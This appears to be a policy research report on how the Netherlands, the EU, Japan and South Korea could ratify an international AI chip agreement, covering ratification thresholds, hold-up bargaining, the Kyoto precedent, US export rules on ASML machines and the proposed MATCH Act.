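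During his visit Sjoerdsma also announced that the Netherlands was joining Pax Silica. The Dutch government had attended the opening meeting in December 2025 without signing, and it took six months to join even though the declaration imposes no legal duties.

The EU's trade agreement with Canada took much longer. The EU and its member states signed it in October 2016. The Dutch lower house approved it by 72 votes to 69 in February 2020, and the Senate by 40 to 35 in July 2022. Most of the agreement had applied provisionally since 2017, so the delay did little harm to Dutch exporters. A chip agreement without provisional application would put more pressure on both chambers, but it would also give opponents more to contest.

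### Whether the European Union would have to join

Approval by the Dutch parliament may not be enough, because Article 207 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union gives the EU exclusive power over its members' common trade policy. In *Werner* and *Leifer* (1995), the EU's Court of Justice held that this power covers export restrictions on dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, even when a government imposes them for security reasons. A ban on selling lithography machines to non-parties is such a restriction, so the Netherlands could promise one to other states only if the EU also joined the agreement or authorised the Dutch promise.

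The Dutch government has some authority independent of the EU. EU rules on dual-use exports allow member states to add national controls for public security, and the Netherlands has used this exception since 2023 to require export licenses for DUV machines. Article 4 of the Treaty on European Union also leaves national security to the member states. But the power to adopt national controls does not clearly include the power to commit to them by treaty. The EU's AI Act makes the division of powers even harder to determine, because the EU also gains exclusive power over international commitments that could affect its common rules.

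The EU has three ways to handle this, and all have precedents.

| Form | Who ratifies | Precedent |
|---|---|---|
| EU alone | The EU | Council of Europe convention on AI |
| Mixed agreement | The EU and individual member states | Montreal Protocol |
| Authorised member states | Member states, with the EU's permission | Arms Trade Treaty |

If the EU joined alone, EU law would bind the Netherlands to the agreement without a ratification vote in the Dutch chambers, but a clause requiring "ratification by the Netherlands" would never be satisfied. A mixed agreement, which the EU and its member states both join, seems most likely because the EU has authority over trade, while its members have at least some authority over inspections and security. If only states could join, the EU could authorise its members to ratify. The Council of the EU, where member governments vote, did this for the Arms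 Trade Treaty in 2014 with the European Parliament's consent.

Other EU member states would not necessarily have to ratify. The EU's trade agreement with Canada needs ratification by every member state before it can apply in full, because it is between Canada on one side and the EU and its members on the other. In a treaty among many states, whose ratifications are required depends on the text. The EU joined the Council of Europe's convention on violence against women in June 2023 although six of its members had not. The Court of Justice had ruled in 2021 that the Council may, but need not, wait for all member states to agree before it concludes a mixed agreement.

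The Council normally decides trade matters by qualified majority, which requires 15 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. Parts of the agreement that fell under foreign and security policy could require unanimity, which would allow Hungary or any other member to block the EU's participation. The Netherlands would also risk breaching its duty of cooperation if it ratified while the EU was still working out a common position. In 2010, the EU's Court of Justice ruled against Sweden for proposing on its own that a chemical be added to an international ban.

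The Netherlands ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1975, on the same day as Belgium, West Germany, Italy and Luxembourg. The five had waited for Euratom, the European nuclear community, to agree with the IAEA on how to share inspections. Ratification of an AI agreement could be delayed in the same way if the EU wanted its own AI authorities to inspect Dutch sites.

Drafters could keep this problem out of the entry-into-force condition with a clause like this:

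> Ratification by the Netherlands counts whether or not other member states of the European Union have ratified. The Union's instrument does not count as that of an additional state, but it counts in place of Dutch ratification if the Union declares that it alone has competence over the obligations in this Agreement.

The clause would determine how the depositary counts ratifications, but not who has competence within the EU. The Dutch government should therefore ask for the Council's authorisation before signing.

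### Japan's lower house can approve a treaty alone

Article 73 of Japan's constitution lets the cabinet conclude treaties with the approval of the Diet, the two-chamber parliament. Since 1974 governments have sought that approval for treaties that require legislation, require spending or have great political importance. An AI agreement with inspections would need approval because it would meet at least two of these criteria.

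Under Article 61 of Japan's constitution, the lower house's decision on a treaty stands if the upper house rejects the treaty and a joint committee cannot resolve the disagreement, or if the upper house takes no final action within 30 days, not counting recesses. The 30-day rule applied to the revised security treaty with the United States. The lower house approved it in May 1960 while crowds protested outside, the upper house did not vote, and approval became automatic on 19 June.

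In Japan, the laws that would implement a treaty can be harder to pass than the treaty itself. Under Article 59 of the constitution, the lower house needs a two-thirds majority to pass a bill that the upper house has rejected. If the upper house does not act on the bill, the lower house may have to wait 60 days before treating it as rejected. A government with a weak majority could therefore ratify an AI agreement but be unable to pass the law giving inspectors legal powers.

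Japan's government currently looks able to get an agreement through the Diet. In the February 2026 election, the Liberal Democratic Party, led by Sanae Takaichi, won 316 of the 465 lower-house seats, six more than two-thirds. The party and its ally Ishin did not have a majority in the upper house, but the lower house could override it on both the treaty and the implementing laws.

Japanese industry has mixed interests. Tokyo Electron earned around 40% of its revenue in China in the year to March 2025, so a ban on equipment sales to non-parties would hurt it if China stayed out. Photoresist makers depend more on global production of advanced wafers. The state also has money at stake, because a government-backed fund bought the photoresist maker JSR in 2024, and taxpayers support Rapidus, which plans to make 2 nm chips in Hokkaido from 2027. A halt to new leading-edge factories could leave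 Rapidus with an expensive plant just as it was ready to begin production.

Japan can restrict exports quickly. In 2023 it required export licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment by ministerial order, without a vote in the Diet. A treaty that binds future governments is a larger commitment and can take longer. Japan took six years to ratify the Non-Proliferation Treaty because part of the ruling party did not want to give up the option of nuclear weapons permanently, and the nuclear industry feared stricter inspections than its European competitors faced. The government asked the Diet for approval only after the IAEA had offered it terms comparable to Euratom's.

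The Liberal Democrats governed throughout those six years, so Article 61 could not have shortened the delay. A Japanese cabinet would probably be just as slow to submit an AI agreement if its party was divided over Rapidus or if Dutch and American inspections looked more lenient than Japan's.

### South Korea and its factories in China

Article 60 of South Korea's constitution requires the National Assembly's consent for several kinds of treaty, including those that restrict sovereignty, impose a heavy financial burden or require legislation. An AI agreement that limited the output of memory plants and let inspectors into them would need consent on at least one of these grounds. The Assembly has a single chamber of 300 members, and a simple majority can give consent if at least half of the members attend.

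President Lee Jae-myung's Democratic Party and its satellite list won a majority of 175 seats in South Korea's National Assembly in 2024, and the Assembly's term runs until May 2028. Judged by seats alone, Lee's government has the easiest route to ratification among the four. Opponents can still delay a vote in committee or by filibuster, and the government may hesitate to use its majority on an agreement that affects the country's largest industry.

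Ratification in South Korea can take years even when the government has a majority in the National Assembly. South Korea and the United States signed a free trade agreement in June 2007. The United States then demanded better terms for its carmakers, and in 2008 large protests against US beef imports weakened the South Korean government. The two governments revised the text in December 2010, and Congress approved it in October 2011. On 22 November, after an opposition member set off tear gas in the chamber, the Assembly approved it by 151 votes to 7, almost four and a half years after the signing.

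A recent dispute concerned whether the Assembly had to consent. In November 2025 South Korea promised to invest $350 billion in the United States in return for lower tariffs. The government treated the deal as a memorandum that needed only a special law. The conservative opposition argued that such a large financial burden required consent under Article 60. In January 2026 Trump announced that he would raise tariffs on South Korean goods from 15% to 25% because the Assembly had not yet passed the law. The Assembly passed it in March.

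American pressure evidently can speed up a vote in Seoul, but it works best when delay has immediate consequences. It may also cause resentment. If Washington threatened tariffs to get an AI agreement ratified, the opposition could present the inspections as an American demand, even though American plants would face them too.

Chips made up about a quarter of South Korea's exports in 2025, and several million individual South Koreans own Samsung shares. Opposition to production limits would therefore reach well beyond the two memory companies, Samsung and SK Hynix. High-bandwidth memory has been their most profitable product, and an agreement on AI training would directly reduce demand for it.

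Samsung and SK Hynix also have large factories in China. Samsung makes flash memory in Xi'an, SK Hynix makes ordinary memory in Wuxi, and each site provides roughly a third or more of the company's output of that product. Neither site makes HBM. Both need American, Dutch and Japanese equipment, and since the start of 2026 Washington has approved their American supplies one year at a time. If China stayed out of an AI agreement, a ban on selling equipment to non-parties would stop these factories from upgrading unless the agreement exempted them. An exemption would need strict inspection, since it would send advanced equipment to a state the ban was meant to restrict.

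China could also retaliate. After South Korea accepted an American missile-defence system in 2016, Chinese authorities closed many of the South Korean company Lotte's supermarkets in China, and Lotte later gave up its supermarket business there. Seoul has kept such risks in mind. In November 2026 it signed the San Francisco Declaration, a promise by ten Pax Silica members to protect AI supply chains. A person familiar with the matter told Korea JoongAng Daily that the text did not single out China (*Seoul joins U.S.-led AI pact as Washington rallies allies before Trump-Xi talks*). South Korea would find an AI agreement much easier to ratify if China joined at the same time.

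### Likely times and obstacles

The legal paths in this table are set by law, the seat numbers are reported election results, and the last two columns are judgements. The times are counted from signature and assume that the agreement limits chip production and allows inspections.

| State | Legal path | Balance in parliament | Likely time | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, treaty | Two-thirds of senators present | Democrats 56, Republicans 44; 11 Republicans needed | 1–3 years under a willing president; unlikely before 2029 | The president must submit it, then Republican votes |
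| United States, statute | Majority in both houses; usually 60 senators to end debate | Four Republican senators needed | 1–2 years under a willing president | Opposition from the president and AI companies |
| United States, executive agreement | President alone | No vote | Weeks or months | No new powers for inspectors; easy to reverse |
| Netherlands | Both chambers, under Article 91; probably the EU as well | Coalition has 66 of 150 lower-house seats | 1–3 years; longer if the EU waits for all its members | Division of powers with the EU, and losses for ASML |
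| Japan | Diet approval; lower house prevails under Article 61 | Liberal Democrats won 316 of 465 lower-house seats | 6–12 months if the ruling party agrees; several years if not | Divisions within the ruling party over Rapidus and inspections |
| South Korea | National Assembly consent under Article 60 | Democratic Party and its satellite list won 175 of 300 seats | 6–18 months with China in the agreement; 2–4 years without it | Memory exports and factories in China |

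## What a required state can demand in return

If an agreement cannot enter into force without a particular state, that state's government can ask for something in exchange for ratifying. Economists call this hold-up. The government does not have to dislike the agreement. A South Korean government that wanted limits on AI could still delay its ratification until the others made an offer. Its demand has an upper limit:

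highest price = value of the agreement to the others − value to them of going on without that state

Going on without a required state could mean a smaller agreement, a later one or none at all. When an agreement requires five states, their combined demands can outweigh its value, even if each state's demands seem acceptable alone. The last state to ratify is in the strongest position because the other four have already given up their leverage, so all five have a reason to wait.

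### Why a high threshold can still help

Suppose that limiting chip output costs a producing state $6 billion, and that the resulting reduction in danger from AI is worth $2 billion to each of the five producers, including that state. No state would act alone, because it would spend $6 billion to gain $2 billion. The table shows what happens if an agreement needs a minimum number of ratifications and gets exactly that number.

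| Ratifications needed | Gain for each party | Gain for each state that stays out |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | $0 | $6 billion |
| 4 | $2 billion | $8 billion |
| 5 | $4 billion | No state can stay out |

If only four of the five states must ratify for the agreement to take effect, each state would prefer to stay out while the other four ratify. If all five must ratify, a state that refuses gets nothing, so ratifying is its best choice. *The Making of International Environmental Agreements* (2005) reaches a similar result for identical countries. In earlier models without a threshold, agreements among more than three countries tended to be unstable, but a threshold can sustain much larger ones.

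Carraro, Marchiori and Oreffice (2003), in *Endogenous Minimum Participation in International Environmental Treaties*, ask why governments accept a rule that constrains them. In their model, countries first choose a participation threshold, then decide whether to join, and finally set their policies. Even countries that do not intend to join may agree to the threshold, presumably because they benefit from the coalition it holds together. Black, Levi and de Meza (1993), studying greenhouse gases, found that the best threshold varies little with circumstances and that having many countries may improve a treaty's prospects. Drafters of a chip agreement cannot count on the advantage of having many countries, because there are only five main producers.

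The example works because the five states are alike. Suppose instead that one of them worries less about AI and gains only $1 billion from each party's limits. It would lose $1 billion by ratifying, while the other four would gain $16 billion between them. A $1 billion payment would cover its loss, but its veto lets it ask for up to $16 billion.

Other states may not know how little a required state would accept. Cope and Morrow, in *The Limits of Information Revelation in Multilateral Negotiations*, find that states will reveal how they would trade one issue against another, but not the minimum terms they need for ratification. Negotiators therefore cannot always tell whether a state needs a concession or would ratify without it.

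*Flexible Integration* (Harstad 2006) concludes that the participation threshold should be higher when each country's participation greatly benefits the others, and lower when countries differ widely. Both conditions apply to chip producers, so the result does not settle how high their threshold should be. The model also leaves out side payments, which states make to win another state's consent. *Minimum Participation Rules with Heterogeneous Countries* (Weikard, Wangler and Freytag 2015) finds that requiring every country to participate would be efficient, but that a country with enough influence over the rule may secure a lower threshold and then free-ride.

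A high threshold works best when every required state gains more than it loses from the agreement and believes the others will not go ahead without it. Hold-up is the bigger problem if one state expects to lose or can hide how much it would gain. Since TSMC, SK Hynix and ASML would probably all lose sales, drafters should expect some hold-up.

### Russia and the Kyoto Protocol

The Kyoto Protocol of December 1997 limited the greenhouse gas emissions of industrialised countries. To take effect, it needed ratification by 55 states, including industrialised countries that had produced at least 55% of that group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions. The United States accounted for 36.1%, Russia for 17.4% and Japan for 8.5%. No country had a veto at first, since none had produced more than 45% of those emissions.

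In March 2001 President George W. Bush rejected the Kyoto Protocol. The remaining countries had 63.9% of emissions, so to reach the required 55% they could lose only another 8.9 points. Russia's share was almost twice that, and Japan's was just below it. As Harstad notes, the 55% rule made Russia pivotal and unable to free-ride. But it also gave Russia a strong bargaining position.

Russia won its first concession that November at a conference in Marrakesh. The other governments raised the limit on the carbon from forest management that it could count towards its target from 17.6 million to 33 million tonnes a year. In May 2004 the EU and Russia concluded their talks on Russia joining the WTO, and President Vladimir Putin said this would help ratification. Russia ratified the protocol in November 2004, and it entered into force on 16 February 2005, more than seven years after its adoption.

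Iceland became the 55th state to ratify the Kyoto Protocol in May 2002, and by the end of that year the main thing missing was Russia's ratification. Russia took almost two more years to ratify. The delay did limited harm because the emission limits applied only from 2008. If an AI agreement were meant to limit training as soon as it took effect, the same delay would mean almost two years without those limits.

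Russia probably had other reasons to delay besides bargaining. Putin's economic adviser, Andrei Illarionov, campaigned against the protocol, and Russia expected to earn less from selling spare emission allowances after the largest likely buyer had left. The EU could not be sure whether Russia needed the trade deal or merely wanted it. Russia also had to wait for part of what it sought, and joined the WTO only in 2012.

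The protocol might have failed if the threshold had been 65%, because the United States could then have blocked it alone. The actual threshold of 55% let the protocol survive without the United States, the largest emitter, but it then needed almost everyone else. A chip agreement that required any four of the five producers would have the same weakness, because once one refused, each of the others would have a veto.

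### The odds of five ratifications

If five states each have a 90% chance of ratifying in time, and their decisions are independent, the chance that all five do so is 0.9⁵, or 59%. At 80% each, it is 33%. An agreement that needed any four of the five would have a 92% chance in the first case and 74% in the second.

The decisions would not really be independent, since all five governments would be watching Washington and Beijing. Suppose there is an 80% chance that relations between the two are good, in which case each state has a 95% chance of ratifying. If relations are bad, each has only a 20% chance. Each state's overall chance is still 80%, but the chance that all five ratify almost doubles:

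| How the decisions are linked | All five ratify | At least four ratify |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 33% | 74% |
| Partly linked, as in the example | 62% | 78% |
| Fully linked (all ratify or none do) | 80% | 80% |

*Negotiating Environmental Agreements under Ratification Uncertainty* (Köke and Lange 2013, an early conference draft) finds that a treaty should require every country to ratify if the uncertainty affects all of them equally, but that requiring fewer may be better if each country has its own risks. For a given level of commitment, the paper calculates the expected number of parties by multiplying the number of required ratifications by the chance of obtaining them. If the states' decisions are independent, requiring all five states to ratify gives 1.6 expected parties, and requiring four gives 2.9. If the decisions are fully linked, the figures are 4.0 and 3.2. In the partly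 linked example, both rules give about 3.1.

This calculation assumes that each state's willingness to ratify is fixed. In Köke and Lange's model, a higher threshold also makes ratification more attractive, because each state gets more partners in return for its own costs. But the model treats countries as interchangeable, whereas an agreement without South Korea would be much weaker than one without Japan.

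Mershon Center's *The Power of One Country to Influence Treaty Ratification* (2019) presents research on how countries follow others in ratifying agreements. Early ratification by the United States might therefore lead Japan and South Korea to ratify too. But hold-up gives each government a reason to delay, because it can ask for more if it ratifies last.

### What chip states might ask for

Much of the bargaining would happen before states sign. *Sign, then Ratify*, a game-theoretic study of environmental treaties, argues that a reluctant state does better to refuse to sign than to sign and then not ratify, so the threshold mainly affects the negotiations. But new governments and parliaments can reopen the question after a state has signed, as happened in the United States with Kyoto.

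The most obvious demand is compensation for lost sales. South Korea exported roughly $170 billion of chips in 2025, so if the agreement reduced that by a tenth, Seoul could claim $17 billion a year. Governments would also dispute how much Korean companies would have sold without the agreement. *Side payments*, a study of small groups of countries that cooperate on climate policy, finds that payments can attract new members but would cost tens to hundreds of billions of dollars a year. It also identifies problems with the payments' political feasibility and credibility. A Korean government would have good reason to doubt that foreign parliaments would still fund the payments ten years later.

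Drafters could reduce that doubt by making the agreement's entry into force depend on funding commitments. *Thresholds for entry into force of the Statute of the Advisory Centre*, from the UN's trade law body, UNCITRAL, sets out a draft clause that requires both a number of ratifications and a minimum total of mandatory contributions from members. A similar clause for a compensation fund would assure chip producers that the money had at least been promised, though it could give the largest contributors a veto too.

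Security guarantees would matter most to Taiwan, and they would be the hardest to provide. The United States ended its defence treaty with Taipei in 1980, and a new one would probably keep China out of the AI agreement. South Korea and Japan already have defence treaties with Washington, so they might instead ask for a promise of help if China restricted their trade.

A state might also ask for a seat or a veto on the agreement's council. *Inducing Cooperation through Weighted Voting and Veto Power* finds that members with the least incentive to cooperate may need extra votes, and sometimes a veto. The other parties give up nothing at first, but the state could keep withholding its cooperation to extract concessions after the agreement enters into force. A veto limited to the confidentiality of factory inspections would be safer than one over training limits.

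Access to chips and AI models has become a more serious concern since June 2026. According to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026), a US export-control directive that month required Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for everyone until the government lifted the controls. Japan or the Netherlands could reasonably ask for a promise that they would not lose access this way again.

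An essay by Forethought, a research organisation, goes further and proposes that chip-supplying states keep supplying the United States only if they get access to frontier AI on equal commercial terms, with comparable access for their militaries. Under this proposal, they could threaten to sell chips and equipment to China instead, and could demand "kill switches" that would let them destroy US data centres if Washington later broke the deal. The essay concedes that selling to China is far outside current political debate. Brookings advises states not to use their supply positions as pressure at all, because this would invite confrontation. A written guarantee of access would be much easier to negotiate than one backed by either threat, but a required state would have to trust Washington to honour it.

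Governments may prefer to offer weaker terms rather than money, since weaker terms need no budget. For example, they could exempt Japan's Rapidus plant or the South Korean memory factories in China. Köke and Lange find that negotiators facing uncertain ratification may lower the level of commitment to improve the odds. In an AI agreement, exemptions could be the most harmful concession if the exempted plants went on making chips outside the limits.

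### Keeping the price down

Requiring any four of the five states would reduce what a reluctant state can demand. In the earlier example, the four willing states could start alone and gain $8 billion together. The fifth state's participation would add another $8 billion, so the most it could demand would fall from $16 billion to $8 billion. But it would now gain $4 billion by staying out, and it would want at least $5 billion to join. The rule therefore weakens the veto but brings back free-riding. In economic experiments, when the rule let someone free-ride, other players often blocked coalitions that would have benefited them.

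A deadline could leave the veto in place at first but limit how long it lasts. If the requirement for a state's participation lapsed after three years, that state could still demand concessions for not delaying the agreement until then, and for taking part afterwards, but it could no longer block the agreement forever. The nuclear test-ban treaty has no such deadline and provides only for conferences on how to speed up ratification. If a major producer was still missing from a chip agreement after the lapse, the parties could start with only part of the agreement, as the 2010 cocoa agreement allowed.

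Drafters could also reserve some benefits for early ratifiers. A state might receive full compensation if it ratified within a year, half in the second year and none after that. The other parties would be tempted to restore the payments for a latecomer they still needed, so the deadline would be more credible if the fund had already divided the money among the early parties. Council seats could work the same way. If all five states agreed to deposit their ratifications on the same day, none could gain by being last.

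A state can demand less in return for its consent when the other parties have a good alternative to it. For example, the Dutch government could demand less if US export rules already restricted ASML's sales without Dutch approval.

### Pressure from outside

Governments that want the agreement to fail may also press a required state not to ratify it. *Distributional Conflict Between Powerful States and International Treaty Ratification* argues that powerful states that prefer the status quo should discourage others from ratifying. If China opposed the agreement, South Korea would be an obvious target because of its factories in China. Beijing could promise those factories easier treatment or reliable rare-earth supplies if South Korea delayed ratification. Nobody could easily prove that such an offer had caused the delay, since parliaments are often slow anyway.

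China can also offer membership elsewhere. In July 2026 it launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 founding members, according to Brookings.

Washington could also apply pressure. Brookings cites a Reuters report on a draft State Department letter that says states cannot combine the Pax Silica declaration with "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict with those of the United States. It is unclear whether the department sent the letter, but the wording could cover an AI agreement that an American president disliked. Brookings expects that Washington could also respond to independent efforts by middle powers with licence conditions on advanced processors, tighter cloud contracts, pressure through security ties, or semiconductor tariffs.

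The other parties could promise to help any required state that China or the United States punished for ratifying, for instance by replacing lost materials from shared stockpiles. This would make threats less effective, but the promise would have to apply before the agreement entered into force, because until then pressure on a single state could still block it.

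## US export rules in place of allied ratification

The United States already restricts some exports from the Netherlands and South Korea without the consent of either country's parliament. It claims authority over foreign goods that contain American parts or are made with American technology, and few advanced chips or chipmaking machines fall outside both categories. If US rules could replace Dutch or South Korean ratification, an AI agreement would require fewer parties, and fewer states could withhold ratification to win concessions.

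### How US law reaches foreign goods

The US Commerce Department applies two tests to goods made abroad. The de minimis rule looks at their parts:

US share = value of controlled US parts ÷ price of the finished product

Under the usual rule for China, a foreign-made product needs a US licence if controlled US parts make up more than 25% of its value. A part counts as controlled only if it would itself need a US licence for the same destination. For example, a Dutch machine that sells for $60 million and contains $9 million of controlled US parts has a US share of 15%, so the seller needs no US licence under this rule. For some products, however, Washington has set the threshold at zero, so a single controlled part is enough to require a licence.

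The foreign direct product rule (FDPR) can apply to goods without any American parts if they are the direct product of US technology or software, or if they come from a plant whose main equipment is such a product. Each version of the rule specifies which products and which destinations or customers it covers. A 2020 version forced TSMC to stop making chips for Huawei, because TSMC's plants use American tools.

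South Korean HBM falls under the FDPR for the same reason. On 2 December 2024 the United States announced that it was adding HBM to its control list and would require a licence for sales to China, including sales by Samsung and SK Hynix. Companies had to comply by the end of the month, and South Korea's National Assembly had no vote on the rule.

The December 2024 package also contained two new foreign direct product rules (FDPRs) for chipmaking machines. One covered certain advanced machines going anywhere in China, and the other covered a wider range of machines going to listed Chinese companies. Both exempted exports from more than 30 countries, including the Netherlands and Japan, mostly allies that Washington trusted to run similar controls themselves. South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore, Malaysia and Israel were not exempt. The rules also applied to ASML machines re-exported from a third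 country, as Dylan notes.

### One ASML machine, rule by rule

ASML's NXT:1980i, a DUV immersion machine, is older than the company's best models, but Chinese plants can make 7 nm chips with it. The table follows one such machine from the Netherlands to a Chinese plant that makes advanced chips, assuming a US share of 15%.

| Period | Rule that applies | Who decides on the export |
|---|---|---|
| Before October 2023 | De minimis threshold of 25% | ASML, which needs no licence |
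| October 2023 to September 2024 | De minimis threshold of zero for this class of machine, if the customer makes advanced chips | United States |
| From September 2024 | Dutch licence requirement, which displaces the US one | Netherlands |
| From December 2024 | FDPR, with an exemption for exports from the Netherlands | Netherlands, or the United States if the machine comes from South Korea or Singapore |
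| Under the proposed MATCH Act, if Dutch controls fall short | Any US content or technology | United States, with a policy of refusal in the Senate version |

In this case, the US rule served as a stopgap. Washington asserted authority over the machine, then gave that authority up once the Netherlands had adopted a matching rule. The machine and its parts did not change in those years.

### The US–Dutch talks from 2022 to 2024

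Before it had these rules, Washington relied on persuasion. During President Trump's first term, a Chinese customer was due to receive an EUV machine whose US content was below the threshold, so the United States could not block the sale itself. According to *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill*, a partisan newsletter article by amuse on X opposing the bill, Secretary of State Mike Pompeo raised the sale with the Dutch prime minister, Mark Rutte. The Americans showed the Dutch an intelligence assessment, the export licence lapsed, and ASML never shipped the machine.

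The talks on DUV machines took much longer. In Dylan's account, the United States restricted exports of 11 types of its own chipmaking equipment in October 2022 and asked its allies to do the same. The Dutch trade minister, Liesje Schreinemacher, replied the next month that the Americans could not simply impose such changes "because the Americans need us too." President Biden raised the matter with Rutte at the White House in January 2023, and the two governments reached an unpublished deal later that month.

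In June 2023 the Netherlands adopted controls on ASML's most precise immersion machines. In September it issued licences that let ASML keep shipping them to China until January 2024. ASML reportedly sent China 21 DUV machines in October and 16 in November, and China's share of its immersion sales rose from 26% in 2022 to 45% in 2023. US officials had not expected this, and one said that a commitment had been "garbled or misunderstood or not totally embraced". Prime Minister Mark Rutte reportedly reprimanded ASML's chief executive, Peter Wennink, in person, and the Dutch government revoked licences for two models in January 2024.

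In October 2023, Washington set the zero threshold for older machines such as the NXT:1980i. The Netherlands adopted its own controls on them in September 2024, 20 months after the January 2023 deal. That is faster than most ratifications, but the deal covered only one product from one company, and the Dutch parliament did not have to approve a treaty.

### What former officials said about Dutch leverage

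Dylan used these talks to test whether control of a chokepoint gives a smaller state influence over a larger one. He chose ASML, the only maker of EUV machines, as the case where such influence was most likely. If ASML gives the Dutch government little leverage, other chokepoints probably give their governments less. He spent a few weeks on research and interviews with senior former US and Dutch officials, then coded their answers to questions such as whether the Netherlands would have acted on the same timetable without American pressure. The published essay is a preview of a longer paper.

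Some evidence suggests the Dutch did have influence. US officials described the October 2022 controls, which hurt American toolmakers first, as a "down payment" to win allied support. The Dutch also had capable officials and close contact with ASML. The zero threshold even helped the Dutch in one way, because they could tell Beijing that Washington had forced them to act.

Dylan concludes that ASML by itself gave the Dutch government little leverage. The United States would not have adopted the October 2022 controls unless it expected them to slow Chinese chipmaking, and the two governments had agreed in advance on the timetable for the Dutch controls. None of the former US officials cited fear of Dutch retaliation as a reason for delaying the foreign direct product rule. They mentioned the value of alliances and some concern that foreign companies would remove American parts from their products.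 Several thought in hindsight that they should have pressed harder.

Dylan sets three conditions for real leverage:

1. The leading power cannot easily replace what the smaller state controls.
2. The leading power would lose more than the smaller state if the supply stopped.
3. The smaller state can withstand retaliation for as long as it needs to.

The Netherlands meets only the first condition. If it stopped deliveries of EUV machines, it would destroy much of ASML's business, and the United States could withhold the American-made light sources the machines need.

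The study has a small sample and covers only one negotiation, so it is weak evidence for a general rule. Its interviewees were describing their own decisions, and the Americans among them may understate how much they conceded. The Dutch never threatened to stop EUV deliveries, so the talks do not show how Washington would have responded to such a threat. The talks also took place under a president who valued alliances, and a different president might have used the FDPR immediately.

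The finding applies less well to ratification. The Dutch government would have to halt ASML's sales and bear the loss to use the company as a threat, but it could hold up an AI agreement just by leaving a bill waiting in parliament while ASML went on selling. The Netherlands could therefore have more leverage as a required party than it had in the export talks, unless US rules gave the other parties a way to restrict ASML without Dutch cooperation.

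### The MATCH Act

Congress has been considering a law that would provide such a way. The U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026), which two senators from each party introduced in April, would work as follows:

1. Within 60 days of enactment, the Commerce and State Departments list the machines and Chinese plants that the law covers. The machines must include all DUV immersion machines and the tools that etch and fill the vertical connections in stacked memory.
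2. US diplomats immediately ask the countries that make such machines to adopt matching controls, and they brief Congress after 90 days.
3. By day 150, the two departments certify for each country either that it has matching controls or that diplomacy has failed and further delay would harm US security. They can extend this deadline once, by up to 90 days, if the country is already taking concrete steps.
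4. If diplomacy has failed, the Commerce Department applies US controls to that country's machines.

The bill would cover practically every modern machine, because it would apply to foreign products with any US content and to any product containing a chip presumably designed or made with US technology.

The servicing rule may matter more than the sales ban. It covers repairs, calibration, software updates, training and remote troubleshooting at the listed plants, and the Senate bill would require officials to refuse licences for this work. IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) reports that the Chinese memory makers CXMT and YMTC have stockpiled enough DUV machines for three years of expansion, so a sales ban would not stop their growth for some time. According to the same article, yields at Chinese plants would start to fall within 12 to 18 months without ASML's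 maintenance.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026) would give allies more time:

| | Senate bill | House version |
|---|---|---|
| Time for allies to adopt controls | 150 days | 240 days |
| Possible extension | Up to 90 days | Up to 60 days |
| Standard for allied export licences | Policy of denial | Presumption of denial |
| Servicing at listed plants | Licence required, with a policy of denial | Licence required |
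| Expiry | None | Five years after enactment |

Both versions exempt existing foreign-owned plants in China, so Samsung's Xi'an factory and SK Hynix's Wuxi factory could keep getting equipment. Both also let Washington lift its controls once an ally adopts similar ones, but require Washington to restore them within 60 days of finding that the ally has weakened its own.

Under the Senate bill, an administration that wanted to avoid a dispute with the Dutch could certify that Dutch rules already had "the same practical effect". The Commerce Department would then have no duty to act when the deadlines passed.

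The MATCH Act was close to becoming law in early December 2026. The Senate had put it into its version of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defence bill, along with two bills on AI chips. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported in November that the Trump administration had given technical comments on the act without endorsing it. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* quoted unnamed sources as saying that the last committee chairman whose approval was needed had agreed in early December to include the act in the final defence package, and that the three bills had changed little. Congress had not yet voted on the package, although it has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

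### Objections from allies and ASML

The Dutch government told POLITICO that the bill's reach over ASML's sales was unacceptable between partners (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). It also disagrees with Washington about how to treat licence applications. In June the trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that he preferred to judge each application separately rather than refuse all those for certain countries, according to Zhang in The Epoch Times. The Netherlands could therefore fail the MATCH Act's test mainly because it sometimes grants licences.

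Dutch politicians are more united against the bill than they are on most questions. Members of parliament wrote to Congress that the restrictions could undermine the technological lead they are meant to protect, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (2026). Prime Minister Rob Jetten planned to raise the matter with Trump at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. If the bill passes, the Dutch government intends to ask the administration not to enforce it.

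The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said that allies should coordinate their export controls rather than have them imposed. *ES ragina JAV neriboti ASML įrangos eksporto į Kiniją*, a Lithuanian news report from tv3.lt, adds that a French trade minister promised a European response if companies such as ASML suffered, without saying what it would be.

Japan has as much reason to object. CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* names Nikon and Canon among the bill's main targets, and Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised* reports that Tokyo Electron earns a larger share of its revenue in China than ASML does. But the Japanese government does not seem to have opposed the bill publicly, perhaps because it prefers to negotiate in private or expects to adopt matching controls.

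IO+ estimates that up to $9 billion of ASML's sales are at risk. ASML's chief financial officer, Roger Dassen, warned that a full servicing ban alone could reduce revenue by 14–15% and operating income by 16–17%. He also argued that the restrictions would speed up Chinese competitors' progress.

American companies also object. In October the National Association of Manufacturers and two other trade groups warned senators that technical definitions written into law would go out of date. The bill's supporters reply that allied companies have been taking business that US controls closed to American firms. A House investigation found that five leading American, Dutch and Japanese toolmakers raised their sales to Chinese state-owned companies from $9.5 billion in 2022 to $26.2 billion in 2024.

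### Designing out American parts

If a single American part gives Washington control over a product, foreign manufacturers have a reason to replace that part. From 1999 the United States treated commercial satellites and their parts as weapons for export purposes, under rules known as ITAR. European manufacturers responded by replacing American parts and advertising "ITAR-free" satellites, some of which were launched on Chinese rockets. Congress let the government relax the rules in 2013.

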